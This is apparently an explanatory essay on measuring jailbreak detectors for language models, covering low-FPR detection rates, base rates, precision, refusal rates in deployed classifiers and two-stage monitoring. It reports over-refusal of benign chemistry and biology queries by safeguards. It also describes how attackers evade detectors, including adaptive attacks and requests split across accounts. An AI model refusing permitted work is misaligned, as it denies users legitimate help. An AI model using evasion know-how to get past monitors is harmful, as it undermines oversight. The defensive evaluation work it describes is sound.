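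Small dents in an ROC curve may be due to chance, because curves drawn from samples are rarely concave. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating ratings of medical images, avoids curves with noticeable hooks below the diagonal, partly because these do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data. Jailbreak researchers have less reason to dismiss such hooks, because refusal-based scores have often ranked prompts backwards. A dent that reappears on a second set of prompts is probably real.

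### Two detectors whose curves cross

Suppose two detectors both give benign prompts normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector A gives jailbreaks a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector B gives them a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Gneiting and Vogel state the AUC for two normal distributions, which in this notation is

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₀² + σ₁²))

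where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 for detector A and Φ(2.5/√5) = 0.87 for detector B. Under the labels that Gneiting and Vogel propose, both are "strong".

| FPR | TPR, detector A | TPR, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 38% |
| 1% | 37% | 53% |
| 5% | 64% | 67% |
| 10% | 76% | 73% |
| 20% | 88% | 80% |

Detector A has the higher AUC, but at an FPR of 0.1%, detector B catches almost three times as many jailbreaks. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of 6.7%, where both detectors catch 69%. An operator who needs an FPR below 6.7% should choose B.

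The AUC hides this because it gives equal weight to equal widths of the FPR axis. The part of the curve with an FPR below 0.1% is only 0.001 wide, so it can add at most 0.001 to the AUC. A detector that caught no jailbreaks up to an FPR of 1% and all of them beyond it would have an AUC of 0.99.

Richardson and colleagues advise against comparing AUCs when the curves cross. The area up to a chosen FPR is more informative, although the result depends on that choice. Dividing this partial area by the chosen FPR gives the average TPR over the range. Up to an FPR of 10%, the average is about 59% for A and 64% for B. Up to 1%, it is 26% for A and 47% for B.

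Detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of jailbreaks at the same FPR. If jailbreak scores had the same spread as benign scores, an AUC of 0.87 would imply a TPR of about 7% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with B's 38%. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) report an AUC of 0.87 for predicting which attacks succeed on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Their score measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a reply, and they say it is not an attack detector. An operator who wanted to use it as one could not tell from the AUC how many attacks it would catch at a strict threshold.

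Real detectors can also rank differently by AUC than by detection rate at a fixed FPR. On Llama 3, Tehabsim and colleagues measured a higher average AUC for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (0.962) than for a linear probe (0.938), but at a target FPR of 1%, the probe caught 41.6% of jailbreaks and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics caught 17.4%.

### MULI and very low false-positive rates

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) argued that a detector of toxic prompts should be judged by its TPR at a very low FPR. They reasoned that toxic prompts are rare, so even an FPR of 5% would disrupt the service for many ordinary users.

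The first approach was to sample 100 replies to each prompt and count the refusals. In a trial with 100 benign and 100 toxic prompts, this caught no toxic prompts at an FPR of 1%, probably because the model refused some benign prompts all 100 times and the threshold could not be set high enough to exclude them. Token probabilities avoid this ceiling because they can distinguish a refusal rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99%.

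Their detector, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), uses each vocabulary token's probability of being the first token of the reply. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), standardizes the result, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the products. Sparse logistic regression sets the weights by training on labelled prompts with a penalty that pushes most weights to or near zero.

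A version that used log-probabilities instead of log-odds worked equally well. The compliance–refusal score with one-token openings is a special case of that version, with positive weights for refusal tokens, negative weights for compliance tokens and zero weight for all other tokens. Using raw probabilities reduced the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 42.5% to 0.3%, which suggests that much of the evidence is in differences between very small probabilities.

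The main test used 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts from ToxicChat, with Llama 2 7B as the model.

| Detector | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 97.7% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 94.6% | 34.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard | 95.5% | 49.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 94.9% | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |

Accuracy makes the detectors look similar. Flagging nothing at all would have an accuracy of 92.9% on this test set.

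The last column is more precise than the data allow. An FPR of 0.01% on 4,721 benign prompts would mean less than half a false positive, so the threshold is the highest benign score. By the ranking rule, such a threshold has an expected FPR of about 0.02% on new prompts. At 0.1%, four benign prompts score above the threshold, and its true FPR would be between about 0.04% and 0.19% nine times in ten. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 42.5% and 5.2%.

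A better explanation for part of the gap is that MULI had trained on other prompts from ToxicChat. Hu and colleagues also tested it on an OpenAI dataset that it had not trained on. Two versions of MULI caught 24.9% and 25.9% of the toxic prompts in that dataset at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 14.6% for Llama Guard and 15.1% for OpenAI Moderation. MULI still did best, but its detection rate was less than twice Llama Guard's, down from eight times on ToxicChat.

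The AUPRC can also stay high despite such a drop. Training MULI on ToxicChat instead of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, lowered its AUPRC on LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts only from 0.982 to 0.959, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 66.9% to 31.3%.

MULI's results provide little evidence about jailbreak detection, because only 91 of the 362 toxic test prompts were jailbreaks and the TPRs combine them with plain toxic requests. Some of the toxic prompts with low scores were inconspicuous jailbreak attempts. Hu and colleagues did not test MULI against adversarial attacks, and they expected it to work poorly on weakly aligned models.

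Later researchers found more information in the model's activations than in its first-token logits. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained a probe that combines the activations from all layers and all tokens of the prompt. Its F1 was 84.5 on ToxicChat and 88.6 on WildGuardMix, which includes jailbreaks. MULI scored 77.8 and 83.8 on the same datasets. The probe has 35 million trained parameters, compared with about 0.13 million for MULI. A simpler probe that only pooled the activations scored 73.5 on ToxicChat, so access to activations was not enough on its own to outperform MULI.

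The size of the improvement is uncertain. Meyoyan and Del Corro report an AUPRC on ToxicChat of 0.829 for MULI and 0.898 for their probe, but Hu and colleagues had reported 0.913 for MULI with a different model and a larger set of test prompts. Meyoyan and Del Corro also report F1 and AUPRC instead of the TPR at a low FPR, so their results don't show which detector is better at a strict threshold. MULI remains a baseline in recent work. *ForeSight* (2026), which predicts harmful output from the first generated token, retrained MULI on labels for harmful replies.

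### Common problems in published evaluations

Many test sets contain similar numbers of benign and harmful prompts. This doesn't bias the AUC, but it leaves too few benign prompts to measure a low FPR. Xin and colleagues' balanced test set has 417 benign prompts, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.24%.

F1, the main result reported for several of the detectors described earlier, depends directly on the mix of positive and negative prompts. If a share π of the test prompts are positive, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), or 67% on a balanced set. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) calculate a baseline of 84.4% for their collection of 16 benchmarks, which implies that about 73% of the prompts are attacks. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% has an F1 of 86% on a balanced set and 24% when 1% of prompts are jailbreaks.

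A detector can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms at its operating point. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu tested a detector that distinguishes harmful replies from refusals, using 14 harmful replies and 226 refusals. The AUC was 0.960, but the F1 was 0.481 and the accuracy 88.3%. These figures imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful replies and raised 27 false alarms, an FPR of 12%. With only 14 harmful replies, each one changes the TPR by 7 percentage points.

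Goehausen and Sousa criticize evaluations that tune a separate threshold for each dataset or don't disclose the operating point. They use one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, the one that gives the highest F1 with an FPR of at most 1%. However, they choose it using predictions for the same prompts on which they report results, although the underlying models weren't trained on those prompts. To match a competitor's FPR, they retune the threshold on each test dataset, which they acknowledge slightly overstates performance.

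Reading a TPR off the ROC curve of a test set has the same flaw, because it uses the benign test prompts to set the threshold, but an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing new traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% FPR on separate prompts, the measured FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%.

Testing on prompts from the same sources as the training data can inflate the AUC too. *When Benchmarks Lie* combined 18 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A classifier can do well on such a collection by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

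### A more useful set of results

A report on a jailbreak detector should give the TPR at one or more fixed low FPRs, with the threshold chosen on separate benign prompts. It should also give the FPR on benign prompts that resemble the intended traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting both for each attack family, with the AUC as a supplementary measure of ranking.

Reporting results by attack family matters because the ROC curve depends on the mix of attacks among the jailbreaks, though not on the ratio of jailbreaks to benign prompts. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each family, weighted by the family's share of the jailbreaks, and the overall TPR at a given threshold is averaged the same way. An AUC of 0.95 could therefore mean perfect ranking for nine equally common families and random guessing for the tenth.

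An average over easy and hard prompts could hide poor detection of the hard ones. In *Before the Last Token*, final-token classifiers caught 96% to 100% of plain harmful requests from two benchmarks but missed many requests inside jailbreak templates. Even within one family, a high AUC does not guarantee a high TPR at a low FPR. In 11 of 16 combinations of detector and model, Tehabsim and colleagues found at least one sizeable family with an AUC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at a target FPR of 5%.

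Each rate needs a confidence interval, whose width depends on the number of prompts used to measure the rate. If a detector catches 400 of 500 jailbreaks in one family, the 95% interval for its TPR is 76% to 83%. If it catches 14 of 19, the interval is 51% to 88%. If it raises 10 false alarms on 10,000 benign prompts, the interval for its FPR is about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. If the detector raised no false alarms, every resample will also have none, and the interval will wrongly suggest an FPR of exactly zero. It is better to report an upper limit of about 3/n, where n is the number of benign prompts. If the threshold was chosen on a calibration sample, each bootstrap round should also resample that set and choose the threshold again.

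Detectors that use refusal probabilities tend to catch more of the jailbreaks that the model refused than of those that succeeded, so their TPR should also be reported separately for the two groups.

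## How many alarms are right when jailbreaks are rare

The ROC curve stays the same when jailbreaks become rarer, but the share of alarms that are right falls. Suppose that N prompts reach a detector and a share π of them are jailbreaks. The detector flags TPR × πN jailbreaks and FPR × (1 − π)N benign prompts. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π TPR / [π TPR + (1 − π) FPR]

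The table applies the formula to 100,000 prompts and a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

As the base rate of jailbreaks falls below 1%, the number of correct alarms falls in proportion, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all prompts are already benign.

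### The ratio that a detector needs

Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives the odds that an alarm is right:

odds = (TPR/FPR) × π/(1 − π)

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to the event of an alarm instead of to a particular prompt. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that an alarm is correct are 90 × 1/999, or about one correct alarm for every 11 false ones.

Solving for the ratio shows what a detector needs for a share α of its alarms to be right:

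TPR/FPR ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

For half the alarms to be right, the ratio of the true positive rate (TPR) to the false positive rate (FPR) must reach 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Even a detector that catches every jailbreak needs an FPR of about 0.1% or less to reach 999. For 90% of the alarms to be right at the 0.1% base rate, the ratio must reach 8,991, which requires an FPR of about 0.01% or less.

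Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this bound for any yes-or-no classifier. The paper studies tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, such a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right, but published evidence suggests ratios of about 2 to 6. The same algebra applies to jailbreaks. Pollanen also notes that rescaling the scores can't raise the ratio, because it leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

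Some jailbreak detectors have likelihood ratios far below 999. The linear probe that caught 41.6% of jailbreaks on Llama 3 at a target FPR of 1% has a ratio of about 42. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 4% of its alarms would be right. In *PIDS-Bench*, two prompt injection detectors had a precision of 89.3% and 81.3% when one prompt in ten was an attack. If one in a thousand were an attack, their precision would be 7.0% and 3.8%.

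One published result almost reaches the required ratio. The main detector in *JailbreaksOverTime*, which retrains every week on its own labels, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%, a ratio of 997. But the test used general-purpose jailbreaks that people had shared online, under the assumption that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The ratio is likely to be lower against attackers who do.

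### Precision measured somewhere else

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how wrong a precision figure can be when an analyst applies it to a different setting. They used financial data, where official calendars show which alarms are right. Their detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden jumps and treats each jump as a sign of an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10.5% had a real announcement. Its precision was 100%, 91.0% and 18.3%, respectively.

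Averaging the first two figures gives an expected precision of 95.5% on the third set, about 5.2 times the measured value. The formula gave 17.7%, within 3.3% of the measured value, although it used the TPR measured on the third set. The first set had no false candidates, so its perfect result could not be used to estimate the FPR.

Adjusting the base rate may not be enough for jailbreak detectors, because the FPR also varies between sources of benign prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. A threshold set to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the benign prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. At a base rate of 1%, these two FPRs would give precisions of 47% and 3%. The probe blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack adapted to the defences, so if all jailbreaks in the traffic were of this kind, every alarm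 would be false.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the mix of negatives affects precision. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when attacks were 2% of cases, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. The test set included some negatives chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks. With only ordinary benign cases as negatives, the precision would be 11.7%, and with only hard ones it would be 3.9%.

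### How common jailbreaks are in real traffic

The best public evidence on base rates comes from chatbots that researchers ran or had access to. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled the first messages that users sent to a public Vicuna demo over two weeks in spring 2023. Of 10,166 messages, 1.75% were jailbreaks and 7.10% were toxic, including the jailbreaks. An automated filter, which missed 1 of 48 toxic messages in a trial, cleared nearly half of the messages without a person labelling them.

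For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They counted 9,845 uses of seven popular jailbreak prompts in 2.64 million turns. If each use was one turn, these prompts made up 0.37% of the turns, and all jailbreaks together made up at least that share.

The base rate of successful jailbreaks is lower than that of attempts. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the reply. The seven prompts succeeded between 16% and 71% of the time, or about 52% overall, so successful uses made up about 0.19% of turns. The two base rates can change independently. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that users' attempts remained stable over time while toxic replies became less common as models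 improved.

Neither dataset is a good guide to how common jailbreaks are on a commercial service in 2026. Both come from services that allowed anonymous use, which may have attracted people who wanted to test limits, and the models were older and easier to jailbreak. The share of jailbreaks in a benchmark, such as the 17% in *JailbreaksOverTime*, is even less informative. According to that paper, testing on providers' traffic would be most accurate, but privacy restrictions make this infeasible.

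### Refusal rates in deployed systems

Providers have published more about how often their safeguards intervene. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained on written rules about allowed and prohibited content. They mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

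*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports lower rates for later systems. In December 2025, the researchers ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which records a classifier's decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, while three earlier designs had rates of 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. Their thresholds came from a target of 0.1% on WildChat, so here the rate on production traffic was lower than on the calibration data.

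The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it is not a false positive rate (FPR). It puts an upper limit on the FPR, since false alarms can't outnumber all alarms, but it doesn't determine precision, which also depends on how common jailbreaks are. If the jailbreaks the system targets make up 0.01% of traffic and it catches 90% of them, 18% of its refusals are correct. That share falls to 1.8% if they make up 0.001% of traffic. The main text of the paper doesn't give a base rate or a precision.

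Published figures for Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, use different units. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the company gave a launch figure of under 5% of sessions for its safeguards. A session can contain many prompts, so this figure can't be compared with a rate per query. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that one restriction, on help with developing frontier AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Neither figure separates correct alarms from false ones.

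The FPR can also be high for particular users even when the average is low. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an FPR of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, falls from 93.2% to 55.6% if refusals by its safeguards count as failures.

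### Why the alarm rate is a poor estimate of the base rate

An operator who knows how often a detector raises an alarm may be tempted to treat this as the share of jailbreaks. The alarm rate a is

a = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR

With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 0.1%, the alarm rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the base rate. Solving the equation for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

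π = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For an alarm rate of 1.089%, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true base rate. But the correction is fragile because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the true FPR is 1.1% and the operator believes it is 1%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true base rate. If the true FPR is 0.9%, the estimate is slightly negative. The FPR of a threshold calibrated on 999 benign prompts can easily be off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

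The alarm rate can also be too low, which happens when misses outnumber false alarms. On WildChat, one toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of user turns and another flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier had missed many toxic turns.

The correction fails completely when a detector never raises an alarm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With an alarm rate of zero, the corrected estimate can't be above zero. The check was an extreme case because it responded only to technical failures and ignored the ratings from the model that judged the conversations. A jailbreak detector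 has a similar problem with a new attack it can't detect.

Labelling a random sample of alarms measures precision without requiring π, TPR or FPR. If 17 of 200 sampled alarms are correct, the precision is 8.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. Multiplying the precision by the alarm rate gives the share of traffic that is detected jailbreaks, which is a minimum for the base rate. Estimating the share of missed jailbreaks requires labelling prompts that raised no alarm. This takes much more work because, in the example, only about one unflagged prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak.

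### What each mistake costs

Whether a precision of 8% is acceptable depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging prompt x has an expected cost of P(benign | x) × C_FA, and letting it through has an expected cost of P(jailbreak | x) × C_M. Flagging is cheaper when

P(jailbreak | x) / P(benign | x) > C_FA/C_M

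By Bayes' rule, the left side is Λ(x) × π/(1 − π), so the operator should flag the prompt when

Λ(x) > (C_FA/C_M) × (1 − π)/π

This rule sets k, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma leaves unspecified. A detector that uses only s(x) can apply the same rule to the likelihood ratio of the score, f₁(s)/f₀(s).

The table shows the result for a jailbreak base rate of 0.1%. As in the earlier example, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for jailbreaks, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Each false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

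| Cost of a miss | Flag when Λ exceeds | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.007% | 21% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.12% | 49% | 29% |
| 100 | 9.99 | 1.2% | 77% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.7% | 93% | 1.4% |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, only 1.4% of alarms are right under the policy that minimizes expected loss. For an alarm at the threshold, the chance of being right is C_FA/(C_FA + C_M), or about 0.1%, where C_FA and C_M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The overall figure is higher because it includes alarms with scores far above the threshold, which are more likely to be right.

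Missing a jailbreak does almost no harm if the model would have refused it anyway. If this is true of half the jailbreaks at every score, the average harm from a miss is halved and the Λ threshold doubles. For detectors that measure a lean toward refusal, the share of jailbreaks the model would refuse is probably largest at the highest scores, so the alarms most likely to be right may prevent the least harm.

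Anthropic made this kind of choice with Fable 5's biology safeguards, which target hazardous biology requests whether or not they use a jailbreak. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology queries, expecting many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). An alarm sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, so a false alarm hurts the user less than a refusal would. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This suggests that many of the earlier alarms were unnecessary, though the company doesn't report how many jailbreaks either version misses.

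### Alarms that trigger a second check

One objection to judging detectors by precision is that an alarm doesn't have to block anyone. If it only sends the prompt to a second detector, a false alarm uses only a little extra computation, and a low threshold is then better under the rule above. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly notes that an extra verification step may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another.

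The objection is strongest when the second check is automated. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, including 1,000 jailbreaks, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector raises 10,890 alarms a day. If people spend two minutes on each, the work takes 363 hours a day, which requires about 45 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Now suppose a low-compute first stage has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It escalates 950 jailbreaks and 49,950 benign prompts, a precision of 1.9%. A second stage, which uses more compute, checks only these prompts. On all traffic, it would have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The system blocks a prompt if both stages flag it, so its overall TPR and FPR depend on how the two stages' errors overlap.

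| System | Jailbreaks blocked | Benign prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Both stages, second stage flags 10% of escalated benign prompts | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Both stages, first stage escalates everything that the second would flag | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

If the two stages' errors are independent within each class of prompts, their ratios of TPR to FPR multiply. The first stage has a ratio of 19 and the second 90, so together they have a ratio of 1,710. In the last row, the first stage saves computation but adds no evidence, because it also flags every prompt that the second stage falsely flags.

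False alarms are likely to overlap when both stages respond to the same feature of a prompt, such as its topic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested another probe, in an early layer of the model, that separated two harmless collections of text better (AUC 0.866) than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones (0.643). A second detector that also responded to topic would tend to make the same mistakes.

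Cunningham and colleagues' final system shows that two stages can work in practice. A probe on the model's activations escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges therefore ended in refusal. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The system added about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran a large classifier on every exchange.

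They also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other, which suggests that the probe adds different evidence. However, they measured the correlation on attempted jailbreaks, while the precision in the table depends mainly on errors on benign prompts.

A low refusal rate is useful only if the system still stops attacks. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. A serious weakness here means an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The final system's rate is lower, but if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

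A second check that uses a different kind of evidence can repeat fewer of the first check's errors. *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes Active Monitoring, which separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, combines the jailbreak with other known harmful questions, and tests whether a model answers them. This test should rarely flag a harmless chemistry question, even if the first detector flagged it because of its topic. At an FPR of 1%, Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the paper's main detector did, but it detected some new kinds of attack that the main detector missed.

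### Testing prompts in batches

An operator can also test a batch of prompts together. A two-sample test compares the batch with a reference sample of ordinary benign traffic, under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies such a test to a model's internal activations. The test needs a reference sample without attacks but no examples of jailbreaks.

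On a dataset of jailbreaks against Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which features of the activations differ, so an analyst can examine them. These features divided the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in a longer template. The abstract describes dilution by benign traffic as a main difficulty but gives no detection rates for different degrees of dilution.

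A simpler test, which uses the average score of a batch of n prompts, shows why dilution matters. Suppose a share ε of the prompts are jailbreaks, and scores have a mean of 0 for ordinary prompts, a mean of 3 for jailbreaks, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The jailbreaks then raise the average by 3ε, while chance variation in the average has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Detecting the batch 75% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate requires a shift of about three of these standard deviations, so n must be about 1/ε².

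| Share of jailbreaks in the batch | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

Counting the prompts above a threshold is more efficient here because most benign prompts then add nothing to the total. At an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%, about 163,000 prompts are enough when 0.1% of prompts are jailbreaks. The 163 jailbreaks would add about 121 alarms to the 1,630 expected from benign traffic.

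Such a test is also very sensitive to harmless changes. If the FPR on benign prompts rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, a batch of this size would have 163 more false alarms, which exceeds the number of alarms from jailbreaks. A rejection shows only that the batch differs from the reference, and a school holiday or a new feature could cause that difference. The reference sample must therefore be recent.

Grouping prompts by account can reduce the dilution, since someone looking for a jailbreak that works may send many attempts. Suppose an operator flags any account with at least five alarms in 100 prompts, using the same threshold. An account with no jailbreaks has a 0.3% chance of being flagged if its false alarms are independent, while an account with ten jailbreaks has a 99% chance. The ratio of TPR to FPR rises from 75 for single prompts to about 290 for accounts.

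However, independence is a strong assumption. A chemist whose questions have an FPR of 26% would almost certainly trigger at least five alarms in 100 prompts, so counting alarms would single out the users whom the detector wrongly flags most often.

Attackers can also avoid the count by using many accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) considers attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and send them among other users' requests, with nothing to link the parts to one person. Each part would pass a detector that judges prompts one at a time. The paper proposes a stateful defence, which judges each new request using earlier requests from the whole stream.
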